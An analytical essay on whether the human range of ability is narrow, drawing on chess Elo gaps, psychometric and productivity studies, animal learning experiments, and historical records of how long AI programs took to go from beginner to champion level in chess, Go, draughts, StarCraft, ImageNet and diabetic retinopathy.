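| 200 | 0.76 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 10 to 1 |
| 770 | 0.988 | 84 to 1 |
| 1,850 | 0.99998 | about 42,000 to 1 |

In a forum debate about the width of the human range, one participant claimed that Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human chess player in history, is closer to the best possible play than to the median player. A critic put the engine Stockfish 15 at about 3620 and Carlsen at about 2850, called the gap "600ish" points, and calculated that the engine was about 13 times better. The first participant accepted the 600 and compared it with the 1,850-point gap between Carlsen and a median player rated 1000.

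The subtraction is wrong, since 3620 minus 2850 is 770. The 13 is also wrong, since a gap of 600 points would mean odds of about 32 to 1, and 770 points means 84 to 1. The comparison with the engine still holds, though, because 770 is much less than 1,850. It also holds with a higher rating for the ordinary player. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* cites 1500 for an average player, which leaves a gap of 1,350. Both ratings for the ordinary player describe people who play chess, and the median human would presumably do worse.

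The claim about the best possible play is less well supported. Grace knows of no particular upper bound on chess performance. The participant later said he meant the best play possible with limited computing resources, but nobody has measured that either.

The 770-point gap also depends on the reference points behind the two ratings. Stockfish's developers explain in their FAQ that match results give only differences in rating. To turn a difference into a rating, you need a player whose rating you already know, and if two groups of players use different reference points, you can't compare their numbers. Stockfish 15 had 3574 points on a Swedish list, *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022), 46 fewer than in the forum debate. Stockfish 15.1 had more than 4000 on some lists. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* uses a later figure of 3700, more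 than 800 points above Carlsen's record of 2882.

Match conditions also affect rating gaps. Top engines draw nearly all their games against each other from balanced positions, and draws pull ratings together. In the FAQ's example, an engine with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws scores 58.5 out of 100, which the formula converts to a lead of about 60 rating points. If only the decisive games counted, the lead would be about 390. Testers can widen the differences by starting games from positions that favour one side. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman says in *elo ratings in stockfish* that engine ratings are known to overstate rating differences in human terms.

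If Carlsen played the engine to remedy this, at a deficit of 770 rating points he could expect to score about 1.2 points from a hundred games, for example two or three draws and no wins. Stockfish's developers think a human would have to play long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins, and they consider it almost impossible to rate the engine on a human scale.

The forum claim is therefore fairly safe about which gap is larger, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. Even at a rating of 4000, the engine would be 1,150 points above Carlsen, still less than the 1,350 between him and an average player. If Kaufman is right, the engine's true lead in human terms is smaller. But the evidence is too uncertain to support a forecast that depends on whether the engine's lead over Carlsen is half of his lead over an average player or only slightly smaller.

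The same two people also argued about the gap between the median player and a very weak one, whom they rated at about 0 Elo. Carlsen leads the median player by 1,850 points and the median player leads the weak one by 1,000, so the first gap is 1.85 times the second in Elo points. The first participant preferred to compare odds. Those leads correspond to odds of about 42,000 to 1 and about 316 to 1, so he concluded that the first gap was 133 times the second.

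The critic's reply seems right that gaps have to add up if you want to put them side by side on a line. Suppose one player has odds of ten to one against a second, who has the same odds against a third. The gap between the first and the third is naturally seen as two equal gaps, so it should be twice as big as either one. Measured by odds, it would be ten times as big. Elo points add up as expected, so they are the better choice for a drawing like Yudkowsky's.

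Elo differences add up only if real games behave as the formula requires. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, show how this can fail. The moves in rock-paper-scissors have no order from best to worst, but ratings can also mislead when there is a clear order. For example, player 1 might beat players 2 and 3 in 60% of games each, while player 2 beats player 3 in 95%. If each pair plays equally often, player 2 scores the most points and gets the highest rating, although player 1 is the favourite against both opponents.

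### Five distances

People who argue about the gap between the village idiot and Einstein may have any of five distances in mind.

| Distance | What it compares | Possible unit |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The blueprints of two minds | Number of differing parts or genes |
| Performance | How well they do a task | Elo points, error rate |
| Rank | Their places in a population | Percentile, IQ points |
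| Development effort | The work needed to move an AI from one level to the other | Researcher-years, computing power |
| Calendar time | The dates at which AI reaches the two levels | Years |

Carlsen and a median player are very close in design, far apart in performance, and separated by about half of all players in rank. None of these distances measures how much work it would take to get a program from one level to the other.

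Even a good performance scale doesn't measure the effort needed to improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program gains 100 Elo points every time its computing power doubles. Gaining 1,000 points takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times the original computing power. Gaining another 1,000 takes about a million times the original. The two gaps are equal in Elo points, but the second requires adding about a thousand times as much computing power as the first. If computing power doubles every two years, each gap takes twenty years to close.

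Forecasting how fast AI will cross a distance requires knowing how much development effort the crossing takes and how quickly people and machines will supply that effort. Other measures of distance help only if evidence links them to effort. The narrow-range argument starts from distance in design, so it needs evidence for every link between design and effort.

Historical records of crossing time avoid much of this difficulty. The start and end of a crossing depend only on order, so renumbering the scale doesn't change the number of years between them. But a claim that AI improved *steadily* during those years does depend on the scale, as does a prediction that extrapolates that trend.

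### Whether there is one line at all

To place minds on a single line, you have to combine their performance on different tasks. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that there is no principled way to do this. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when the range of goals and environments is wider. To reduce this to one number, you would have to list the kinds of task, score each one, weight the scores, and choose a formula to combine them. They think someone else could always make different choices that were about as plausible and get a very different answer.

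Which of two minds scores higher overall can depend on how the tasks are weighted. If a machine scores 90 on language and 20 on handling objects, and a person scores 50 on both, the machine has the higher average, 55 to 50, when the tasks count equally. Its average drops to 37.5 when handling objects counts three times as much as language, while the person's stays at 50. Only a mind that did at least as well as the other on every task, and better on some, would score higher whatever the weights.

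Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to using humans as the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, and people are poor at many things, such as holding much in working memory. An IQ test doesn't solve the problem, because success on its puzzles may go along with wider abilities in humans but might not in a machine. The two therefore expect AI to have a mix of superhuman and subhuman skills and never to pass through a stage where it is like a human overall.

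One reply is that a rough summary can still be useful. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a single general factor predicts a good deal. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this, since they say a single scale loses a huge amount of information *to the extent* that the correlations between abilities are weak. With ten tests, the best single summary captures 55% of the variation in scores if every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, but only 19% if every pair has a correlation of 0.1.

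How useful a single line is for comparing minds is partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ between groups. One number works fairly well for people, perhaps because they share a brain design and, often, similar schooling. A factor found among people doesn't necessarily extend to chimps or AI. AI systems could have a separate factor, for instance because more computing power improves many skills at once, but researchers would have to find it in AI results.

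Instead of placing minds on a single scale of intelligence, a forecaster can estimate separately for each task how long AI will take to get from one mind's level to the other's. Progress on some tasks should help predict progress on others if a strong general factor runs through AI's abilities. If the correlations between abilities are weak, fast progress in chess or translation does little to help predict how long AI will take in physics.

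## How much people differ in test scores, output and learning speed

On simple tasks such as sorting cards, the best person in a thousand is usually only two or three times as good as the worst, but in research laboratories some scientists publish at fifty times the rate of others. People can therefore cite measurements to support the view that the human range is narrow or the view that it is wide.

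### The 2nd person and the 999th

David Wechsler, the American psychologist whose name is still on widely used IQ tests, wanted psychology to have natural constants like those of physics and astronomy. In *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), he complained that researchers were so intent on showing how much people differ that they had hardly considered whether such constants exist for human abilities.

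He gathered about ninety sets of measurements, from samples of about 200 people up to 96,239 American soldiers. For each set he took the figures for the 2nd and the 999th person in every thousand and divided the higher by the lower. In a normal distribution, these two people would be about 2.9 SD below and above the mean. He left out the 1st and the 1,000th to reduce the effect of errors at the extremes. William Stephenson's 1936 review, also called *The Range of Human Capacities*, gives some of the results.

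| Measure | 999th person divided by 2nd |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Hard learning (a substitution test) | 3.81 |

The ratios are small, and they tend to be larger for more complex abilities. The ratios for IQ and body temperature mean little, because IQ and everyday temperature scales have no true zero. In kelvins, which start at absolute zero, the body temperature ratio would be less than 1.01.

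Wechsler's search for constants is also a reason for caution. He had earlier suggested that people differ at most by a factor of 2.718, the mathematical constant *e*. In the book, his ratios seemed to cluster around 1.26 and its powers, such as 2.00 and 2.52. Stephenson wondered whether this was a real pattern or another of Wechsler's "unconscious searches for perfection", but the ratios are small either way.

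A stronger objection from Stephenson was that the range depends on the units. Each year, University College London gave about 400 students an intelligence test with a time limit on each question. Scores were about 50 near the bottom and 400 near the top, a ratio of eight. He thought testing a wide enough range of people could push the ratio into the hundreds.

But a time limit can turn a small difference in speed into a large difference in score. Suppose each question has a 20-second limit, and one student typically needs 18 seconds while another needs 22. The first will answer most questions in time and the second very few, although their speeds differ by only about a fifth. So the London scores show that Wechsler could have found much larger ratios if he had chosen different tests, but not that some students could think eight times as fast as others.

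Memory span is a simpler measure with a real zero. Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, or four or five in reverse order, and few are far from the average. Practice can greatly increase a person's span. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a student who went from 7 digits to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. He was a keen runner and memorised many of the digits as running times. His span for letters stayed at about six, so he had learned a method for remembering digits rather than improved his memory in general.

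This makes it harder to say what Wechsler measured. Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity* points out that he used "capacity" as a synonym for "ability". The capacity of a car's boot, though, is how much luggage it could hold, whatever is in it today. A test score measures what someone can do now, and it may be a poor guide to what they could do with training.

### Output at work

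William Shockley measured the productivity of people in large research laboratories by their publications, and found that some published at least fifty times as fast as others (*On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, 1957). He noted that people differ much less in how fast they can run a mile or speak.

The size of the gap depends on whom you compare. AI Impacts cites the same work for at least a tenfold gap between the top researchers and the least productive group, which was also the largest. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) describes a typical distribution from Shockley's data, in which more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years and a very small fraction wrote a large share of the papers. The ratio between the output of anyone who published and that of someone who published nothing is infinite.

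Shockley later promoted eugenics, and the blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers* traces those views to this study. His counts could still be accurate, but they don't show that the differences are inborn.

The gaps are smaller in most jobs. In *Individual Differences in Output Variability as a Function of Job Complexity*, Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990) combined studies of worker output. After correcting for measurement error and for the narrow range of people in each job, they estimated the SD of output at about 19% of the average in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex ones and 48% in complex ones. In a simple job, someone 1 SD above average therefore produces about 1.5 times as much as someone 1 SD below (119 against 81). In a complex job, the ratio is about 2.8 (148 against 52). Output in sales jobs varied more than this. Wechsler's ratios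 also rose with complexity, although he measured quite different things.

The claim that some programmers are ten times as productive as others is less secure. It goes back to a 1960s experiment by Sackman, Erikson and Grant, in which the slowest of twelve experienced programmers took 28 times as long as the fastest to debug one program. Prechelt (1999) rejected that figure in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman Legend Is Misleading*. The figure pooled people who worked directly at a computer with others who had to submit their programs and wait for the results. It also depends on only two people, the fastest and the slowest, and one of them may just have got stuck. AI Impacts mentions the tenfold claim but calls it debated.

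Scores vary even more in mathematics competitions. The Putnam, an annual contest for university students in North America, has a maximum score of 120. AI Impacts cites one year in which a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. But entrants are usually good at mathematics, and the questions are so hard that the test can't distinguish someone who nearly solved one from someone who had no idea where to start.

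### Monkeys, children and adults

To judge whether the human range is narrow, we need to compare it with the gap between humans and other animals, but few experiments measure both on one scale. One participant in the forum debate about the width of the human range found figures for the *oddity problem*, in which the subject has to pick the odd one out of several objects. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn the task, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138.

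| Way of measuring the gap | Monkeys to young children | Young children to best humans |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in trials | 710 | 622 |
| Ratio of trials | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| Difference in speed (tasks learned per 10,000 trials) | 6.4 | 59 |

The participant subtracted the numbers of trials and concluded that the two gaps were about equal. The human gap is clearly larger if we compare ratios, and about nine times as large if we convert trials to learning speeds. The answer depends on how we define equal gaps, as it does with brain size in mice, chimps and people. The human gap was also measured using young children rather than the weakest adults, so some of it comes from growing up.

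The figures may come from an experiment by Strong, Drash and Hedges (1968) on rhesus monkeys, chimpanzees and humans, which Thomas and Frost (1983) describe in *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in squirrel monkeys*. The subjects had to solve a harder version of the oddity problem, where the objects that belong together aren't identical and may share only a colour or a shape. Only subjects who had already learned other oddity problems reached the required score of 90% correct in two consecutive 30-trial sessions. If learning the task at all depends on earlier training, the number of trials a subject needs is a poor measure of its species' intelligence.

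Bernstein (1961) had used a similar task with an easier standard, 90% correct in one session of 20 or 30 trials, and all his subjects reached it. The apes took between 530 and 640 trials and the monkeys between 940 and 2,060. Like humans, the monkeys differed widely from one another. The slowest needed 1,120 more trials than the fastest, while the fastest needed only 300 more than the slowest ape.

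Small changes to a task can affect learning speed as much as the choice of subject. Thomas and Frost trained four squirrel monkeys on ten practice problems, two of which required picking out the plastic cylinder that differed in size from the others. The monkeys needed an average of 13 trials when the difference was large and 109 when it was small. That is a more than eightfold difference for the same animals and the same rule, compared with a 5.5-fold difference between the young children and the best humans.

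Eyesight can also affect the results. Noble and Thomas (1985) found that the order of difficulty of six oddity tasks differed between squirrel monkeys and humans, and they discuss colour vision as a possible reason. A monkey that can't tell two colours apart may look slow to grasp the rule. Some researchers tried to compare species without relying on learning speed. Macphail (1987) describes how Bitterman looked for different patterns of learning and classed animals' behaviour as "ratlike" or "fishlike". Other researchers criticised that work too.

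The oddity figures are weak evidence for either side, because performance on the task depends on training and the objects used. The figures also support opposite conclusions depending on the arithmetic used.

### Brain size within one species

Brain size, which Alexander used to compare mice, chimps and people, is only weakly related to test scores among humans. *Meta-Analysis of Associations Between Human Brain Volume and Intelligence Differences* (Pietschnig et al., 2015) combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24.

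With that correlation, someone whose brain is 1 SD larger than average should score 0.24 SD higher on average, or about 3.6 IQ points. Squaring the correlation shows that brain volume is associated with only about 6% of the variance in scores. Among people whose brains were all the same size, IQ would still have an SD of about 14.6 points, compared with 15 in the whole population.

Two people can match on the most obvious measurement of the brain and still differ in test scores almost as much as two people chosen at random. This is a problem for anyone who infers similar ability from similar brains. A finer description of the brain, such as how its parts connect, might predict scores better.

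### Practice, selection and luck

A thousand years ago, the median person couldn't read or do written arithmetic. Schools changed that without a comparable change in people's brains. Much of the gap between Carlsen and a median chess player may also come from practice. This matters for the narrow-range argument because people with similar brains can perform very differently if their training differs. It matters less for measuring how long AI takes to cross the human range, since an AI has to beat the champion either way.

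Giving people a task none of them has seen before can reduce the effect of training. Jensen (1963) did this with three groups of schoolchildren, whom he called educationally retarded, normal and gifted. They had to learn by trial and error which responses were correct. He explained the instructions at length and made the task easy enough for every child to improve, so that he could be sure the slow learners understood it. None of the children knew the answers at the start, although some may have had more practice at this kind of learning.

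Studies of output cover people who work in a field, and AI Impacts notes that such people are usually above average at it to begin with. The gap between the best and weakest professional physicists therefore leaves out nearly everyone. But people in one laboratory may also have different jobs. Someone who keeps the equipment running or works on a company's secret product may publish nothing and still be very productive.

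Luck explains some of the differences in publications, but it can't explain the most extreme ones. Suppose every researcher had the same ability and published at random times, averaging 1.1 papers in four years. About a third would publish nothing, which is close to what Zener describes, but only about one in four million would publish ten or more. A laboratory with even a few people that prolific must have staff who differ in ability, effort or opportunity.

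Success can bring more opportunities. A researcher who publishes early, for example, may get more funding and better colleagues, and so publish more later. Aguinis (2015) studied "productivity stars", people who produce far more than everyone else in their field, and found a smaller proportion of them in work with a low ceiling on what one person can produce. Bus driving has a low ceiling because a driver can drive only one bus at a time, whereas a popular novelist can sell a million times as many books as an unknown one. The number of stars in an occupation therefore depends partly on how the work is organised.

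### Tests that guarantee a wide gap

Some of the evidence for a wide human range is circular. In the forum debate, one participant argued that the median human can't invent general relativity or solve the Millennium Prize problems, famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The participant thought most people are closer to a chimpanzee or a rock than to the best humans on such tasks, because most people would score zero, as a chimpanzee or a rock would.

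A critic replied that these tasks are at the limit of human ability by definition. Even if people differed very little in ability, a task that only the best person could do would still separate that person from everyone else. If all adults were between 170 and 171 centimetres tall, you could still put a shelf where only the tallest could reach it, and everyone else would fail completely. Their failure would result from where you had put the shelf, so you couldn't use it to measure how much people differ in height.

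The participant accepted the objection and suggested looking at a whole field, such as mathematics research, where people can make contributions of any size. This is a better test because it doesn't depend on a single very hard task. Putnam scores fall between these two kinds of test. The contest has twelve problems and gives partial marks, but the problems are meant to be too hard for most entrants.

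### How small differences multiply

Wechsler did not think his small ratios ruled out genius. According to Stephenson, Wechsler believed that a genius and a merely superior person differ very little in capacity, but that this small difference leads to vast differences in what they produce. Stephenson found Wechsler's discussion of genius unsatisfactory, partly because it assumed that the ability to see new relationships is rare, whereas Stephenson considered it very common.

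A simpler explanation is that output is the product of several abilities. To publish a paper, a scientist has to find a good problem, solve it, write up the result and get it past reviewers. If abilities at these steps multiply, a scientist who is 2.5 times as good as another at each of the four will produce about 39 times as much (2.5⁴ ≈ 39). With a fifth step, the ratio would be almost 98. Ratios like Wechsler's could therefore produce a gap as large as Shockley's.

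This calculation assumes that the same person is best at everything. If the abilities are independent, someone who is excellent at one step will often be mediocre at the next, and the differences partly cancel out. Suppose the logarithm of each ability follows a normal curve. Multiplying the abilities means adding their logarithms, and the spread of a sum of *n* independent, equally variable terms grows with √*n*. So if the 999th person is *R* times as good as the 2nd on each ability, the same comparison for output gives

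*R*^√*n*.

With *R* = 2.5 and four independent abilities, the ratio is only 2.5², or about 6. Reaching fifty takes about eighteen independent abilities, or between four and five perfectly correlated ones. Real abilities are probably somewhere in between, since mental abilities are correlated in people. Luck and early success can widen the gap further, so one person can publish fifty times as many papers as another without being fifty times better at any basic ability.

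## How long programs took to go from beginner to champion

Researchers can measure how long programs took to go from beginner to champion without settling how far apart people's abilities are. Grace (2015) reported in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* that this took about four decades in chess and about two in backgammon. AI Impacts (2020) published five more detailed case studies that October, and Johnson covered a medical task in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*.

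| Task | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program plays at about 800 Elo | 2006: Rybka 1.2 reaches 2902 Elo | about 49 years |
| Go | By 1987: programs outplay beginners | 2017: AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player | over 30 years |
| English draughts | About 1956, or 1961 at the latest: a program beats novices | 1994: Chinook takes the world title | about 38 years, at least 33 |
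| StarCraft | 1998: bots can beat new players | 2018: AlphaStar beats a strong professional | about 21 years |
| ImageNet image classification | 2012: a network beats the median of five untrained people | 2015: a network beats a trained person | 3 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996: an algorithm performs just below experts | 2016: an algorithm matches experts | 20 years by these dates |

These are the main data from before language models. Several of the dates are guesses, so it helps to know how the researchers chose them.

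### Dating the chess crossing

Grace puts the bottom of the human range in chess at 800 Elo and the top at 2882, Magnus Carlsen's record. She had two charts for dating when programs reached the bottom, and neither gives its sources. One, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, shows a machine at about 800 in 1957, while the other, by L. Stephen Coles, shows one above 1000 around 1950. She used Moravec's chart, partly because he seemed more reliable and partly because a later start shortens the time programs took to cross the human range, which favours the argument that the range is narrow.

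The history of the programs also supports the later date. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) describes a chess algorithm that Alan Turing devised shortly after 1950. No computer of the time could run it, so a person had to spend 15 to 30 minutes working out each move by hand. In 1957, Alex Bernstein's program could play a full game on an IBM mainframe. If Moravec's rating is right, programs played at beginner level almost as soon as they could play at all.

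Grace uses the Swedish rating list to decide when programs reached champion level. In 2006 it gave the program Rybka 1.2 a rating of 2902, above both Garry Kasparov's 2851 and the record Carlsen set later. She rejects 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion, because winning a match doesn't show that the machine had a higher rating. Deep Blue won by 3½ to 2½, and a slightly weaker player than Kasparov could easily have got that score over six games. However, the Swedish testers run programs on standard hardware, so their list wouldn't include a purpose-built supercomputer like Deep Blue. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses 1997 as the year chess AI became superhuman.

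| Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 (Coles's chart) | 2006 (Rybka) | 56 |
| 1957 (Moravec's chart) | 2006 (Rybka) | 49 |
| 1957 (Moravec's chart) | 1997 (Deep Blue) | 40 |
| About 1965 (MacHack, an average club player) | 1997 (Deep Blue) | 32 |

The last row starts from a higher level of play. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) puts an early version of MacHack at about 1500 Elo in the mid-1960s, roughly the level of an average club player. If this rating and Moravec's are both right, programs covered the bottom third of the human range in about eight years and took three or four decades to cover the rest. But according to Thompson and colleagues, MacHack drew one game and lost four in its first tournament, in 1967.

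Errors in the later ratings matter less. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that the best program on the Swedish list gained about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007. If the list overrated programs by 100 points, they reached champion level about two years later than Grace thought. The record is weaker for the early years because the Swedish list starts only in 1984. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* rates the list's leader that year at 1631 Elo and has a program passing human level in 2005. So even on the systematic ratings alone, programs on ordinary computers took 21 years to get from slightly above average to the top.

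Progress during those years was also steady. AI Impacts looked for sudden gains between 1984 and 2018 that equaled at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and found none. The largest gain equaled four years of progress and came in 2008, when the testers moved to faster computers and a new version of Rybka took the lead.

### Dating the Go crossing

Go beginners are ranked 30 kyu, and the number falls as they improve. Above the kyu ranks are amateur dan grades, then professional ones up to 9 dan. Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, but nobody seems to know how good it was. Early programs rarely played in human tournaments, so they had no ratings. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) judges their strength mainly from a chart of informed guesses, some of them by David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program. The chart suggests that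 programs were better than beginners by 1987. They may have reached that level earlier, so the paper gives the time from beginner to champion as over thirty years. If Zobrist's program was already as good as a beginner, it took 49 years.

To date the end of the period, she starts with AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. As with Deep Blue, winning a short match doesn't prove that AlphaGo was the stronger player. But in October DeepMind announced a new version that had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100, odds of about eight to one. Suppose the May version could beat Ke Jie in only 11% of games, odds of about one to eight. Multiplying the two odds gives the October version an even chance against Ke Jie. If the May version was any better than that, the October version was the favourite. The calculation assumes that an advantage over another program carries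 over to human opponents, which isn't guaranteed, but the result leaves a lot of room for error.

Using AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 as the endpoint, instead of its win over Ke Jie, would shorten the time from beginner to champion by only a year. Starting the count at professional level would shorten it much more. AlphaGo first reached that level in 2015, when it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil. No program had beaten a professional without a handicap before. It beat Ke Jie less than two and a half years later. Someone who first paid attention when programs reached professional level would remember very fast progress, although programs had been improving for decades.

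### The other four tasks

The start date for draughts depends on a program by Arthur Samuel that appeared on television in February 1956. It easily beat novices, according to one historical account cited in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), but much of the evidence about its play is indirect. The program was clearly past beginner level by 1962, when it beat a man who became Connecticut state champion four years later. Another program, Chinook, became world champion in 1994 when Marion Tinsley withdrew because of pancreatic cancer after six draws. Chinook never won the title match on the board, but Tinsley was much better than any other human player, so the program had probably surpassed every player except him some time earlier.

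For StarCraft, a computer strategy game, both the start and the end of the period are uncertain. Korzekwa (2020) bases the start on private conversations with people who write StarCraft bots. They thought it had been possible since the game came out in 1998 to write a bot that beat new players without access to hidden information. The end is when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, a professional who had come about 13th in that year's championship series, so AlphaStar had not necessarily reached the top of the human range. The comparison also depends on whether the program is allowed to give commands faster than a human can.

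The diabetic retinopathy case covers only the top of the range. The disease damages the back of the eye, and doctors diagnose it from photographs. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased eyes that a test catches, and *specificity* is the share of healthy eyes that it clears. Johnson averaged the results of 14 ophthalmologists and got a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 95%. The first algorithm she found, from 1996, had 88.4% and 83.5%. It caught more disease than the average expert but raised false alarms for 165 of every thousand healthy eyes, compared with 50 for the experts. In 2016 a Google algorithm reached 97.5% and 93.4%, on a par with eight ophthalmologists. Johnson says the change took around ten years, but her dates are twenty years apart. Algorithms started just below the experts and took two decades to catch up, so a small gap in performance can take a long time to close.

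ImageNet is the best example of AI quickly crossing the range of human performance. The task is to say what a photograph shows, choosing from 1,000 categories, with five guesses allowed. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet scored 84.7%. In 2015 a network from Microsoft scored 95.5%, slightly better than the 94.9% of a person who had practised on hundreds of images.

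Five people are a very small sample, and AlexNet beat their median score but not their best. If beginner level were set at the worst of the five scores, the 2011 contest winner, with an error rate of about 26%, would already have matched it, and going from beginner to champion would have taken four years. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a later review that uses the same template, also finds four years, but it counts from 2013, when programs made about twice as many errors as a trained human, to 2017, when they made half as many.

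Whichever dates we use, ImageNet took years, while chess and Go took decades. One explanation is that ImageNet's human range is narrow. Few people practise the task, so nobody knows how well the best person in the world could do. Many human errors come from not knowing that a category exists or from confusing breeds of dog, and someone can learn the categories without learning to see better. Another explanation is a change of method. AlexNet's success in 2012 brought deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, into the contest. The blogger srconstantin reviewed AI progress in 2017 and found that ImageNet results had improved fairly steadily on a logarithmic scale of errors, apart from a jump in 2012. Programs therefore entered the human range thanks to a breakthrough, after earlier image classifiers had spent at least 14 years below it.

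### Tasks missing from the list

Three of the six tasks are board games and a fourth is a computer game. Grace points out that chess, Go, poker and backgammon programs use different algorithms, but that the underlying problems are similar enough that they could all be exceptions. The crossings also overlapped in time and relied on the same general improvement in computers. If computers had improved twice as fast, several crossings would probably have been shorter, so the six durations are weaker evidence than six independent experiments would be.

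The historical record probably leaves out some tasks where AI went from beginner to champion quickly. Grace mentions arithmetic, narrow perceptual tasks and easy board games as cases where AI took years rather than decades. When a machine masters a task soon after people start trying to automate it, there may be no contests or rating lists that track its progress. Chess is unusually well documented partly because it stayed difficult for so long.

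The list also leaves out slow crossings that haven't finished, because their durations aren't yet known. Suppose AI reaches the bottom of the human range on ten tasks in the same year, and the crossings take 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 years. After 25 years, a researcher would find five finished crossings with an average duration of 15 years, but the average for all ten is 27.5 years. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* rated machines below humans in general dexterity, so dexterity had no finished crossing to include at the time.

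Grace's 2013 report gives another reason to think the recorded cases may be faster than usual. Researchers tend to improve what they can measure, so programs may improve faster at a contest than at the vaguer skill it stands for. Grace trusts measures chosen in advance more than examples picked after seeing fast progress. By that standard chess is a good case, because researchers treated it as a test of machine intelligence long before programs played it well.

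For some tasks, we know when AI reached champion level but not when it reached beginner level. In poker, for example, developers tested their programs almost entirely against professionals and other programs. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* therefore measures progress in poker from "better than average", which the program Loki reached in 1997, to the unbeatable Cepheus in 2015. Crossing this upper part of the range took 18 years in limit hold 'em, a version of poker with fixed bet sizes.

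It is hard to say which of these biases is largest. The list shows that AI doesn't always cross the human range quickly, since a few well-documented slow cases are enough to establish that. It is much weaker evidence about the share of tasks where the crossing is slow.

### Four hours with AlphaZero

These crossing times follow the best program in a field, which usually changes many times along the way. A single program can cross the range much faster. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with only the rules of a game. A neural network proposed moves and estimated who was winning, and a search used both to choose better moves. The program played itself, and a training algorithm adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the games' results.

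AlphaZero began by playing at random, worse than any human beginner. After four hours of training, it was ahead of the chess program Stockfish. It passed the champion program in shogi, or Japanese chess, in under two hours, and the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol at Go in eight hours.

The four hours of training still took a lot of effort. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games, which comes to 20,000 chip-hours, or about 2.3 years of work for one chip. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts the number of games in those four hours at about 20 million. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 5,000 years to play that many. The developers also started with AlphaGo's methods and with chips that did not exist when Bernstein wrote his program.

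AlphaZero doesn't shorten the time chess programs took to go from beginner to champion, since other programs had passed the best humans at least a decade earlier. But it shows that each step along the way doesn't need a new discovery. With a good enough method and enough computing power, a program can pass through all of them in an afternoon. The narrow-range argument predicts this kind of speed, although AlphaZero's speed came from a scalable method and thousands of chips.

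Forecasters mainly need to know how many systems people will get to use while AI is in the human range. If the first system that can do a task at all comes from a training run large enough to surpass the best human, people may see no systems in between. If developers have to wait for more computing power between runs, they will see several. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) provides a way to estimate the number.

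Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. He varied network size, training length and board size. Between random and perfect play, the best rating achievable with a given amount of training computation rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computation. The improvement was smooth, though he had wondered whether there would be sudden jumps, as if a network had learned a key idea. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar results in the games Connect Four and Pentago.

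If the same slope held in chess, going the 2,082 points from beginner to record-holder would take just over four tenfold increases in computation, or about 15,000 times as much. A developer who used ten times as much computation for each new system would release about four systems within the human range, or about two if each used a hundred times as much. These numbers are only an illustration, because Hex is a simple game and Jones wasn't sure that his results would hold elsewhere.

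### From computing power to years

The same idea can turn effort into calendar time for a whole field. Let *G* be the number of Elo points to gain, *e* the points gained each time computing power doubles, and *d* the number of doublings per year. The crossing takes

*T* = *G* / (*e* × *d*) years.

A program must gain 1,500 points to go from 1300, the rating of a modest club player, to 2800, the rating of a world champion. If each doubling of computing power adds 60 points, this takes 25 doublings, or about 33 million times as much computing power. At one doubling every 18 to 24 months, that would take between 38 and 50 years. If computing power instead grows fivefold a year, which is 2.32 doublings, the same 25 doublings take about 11 years.

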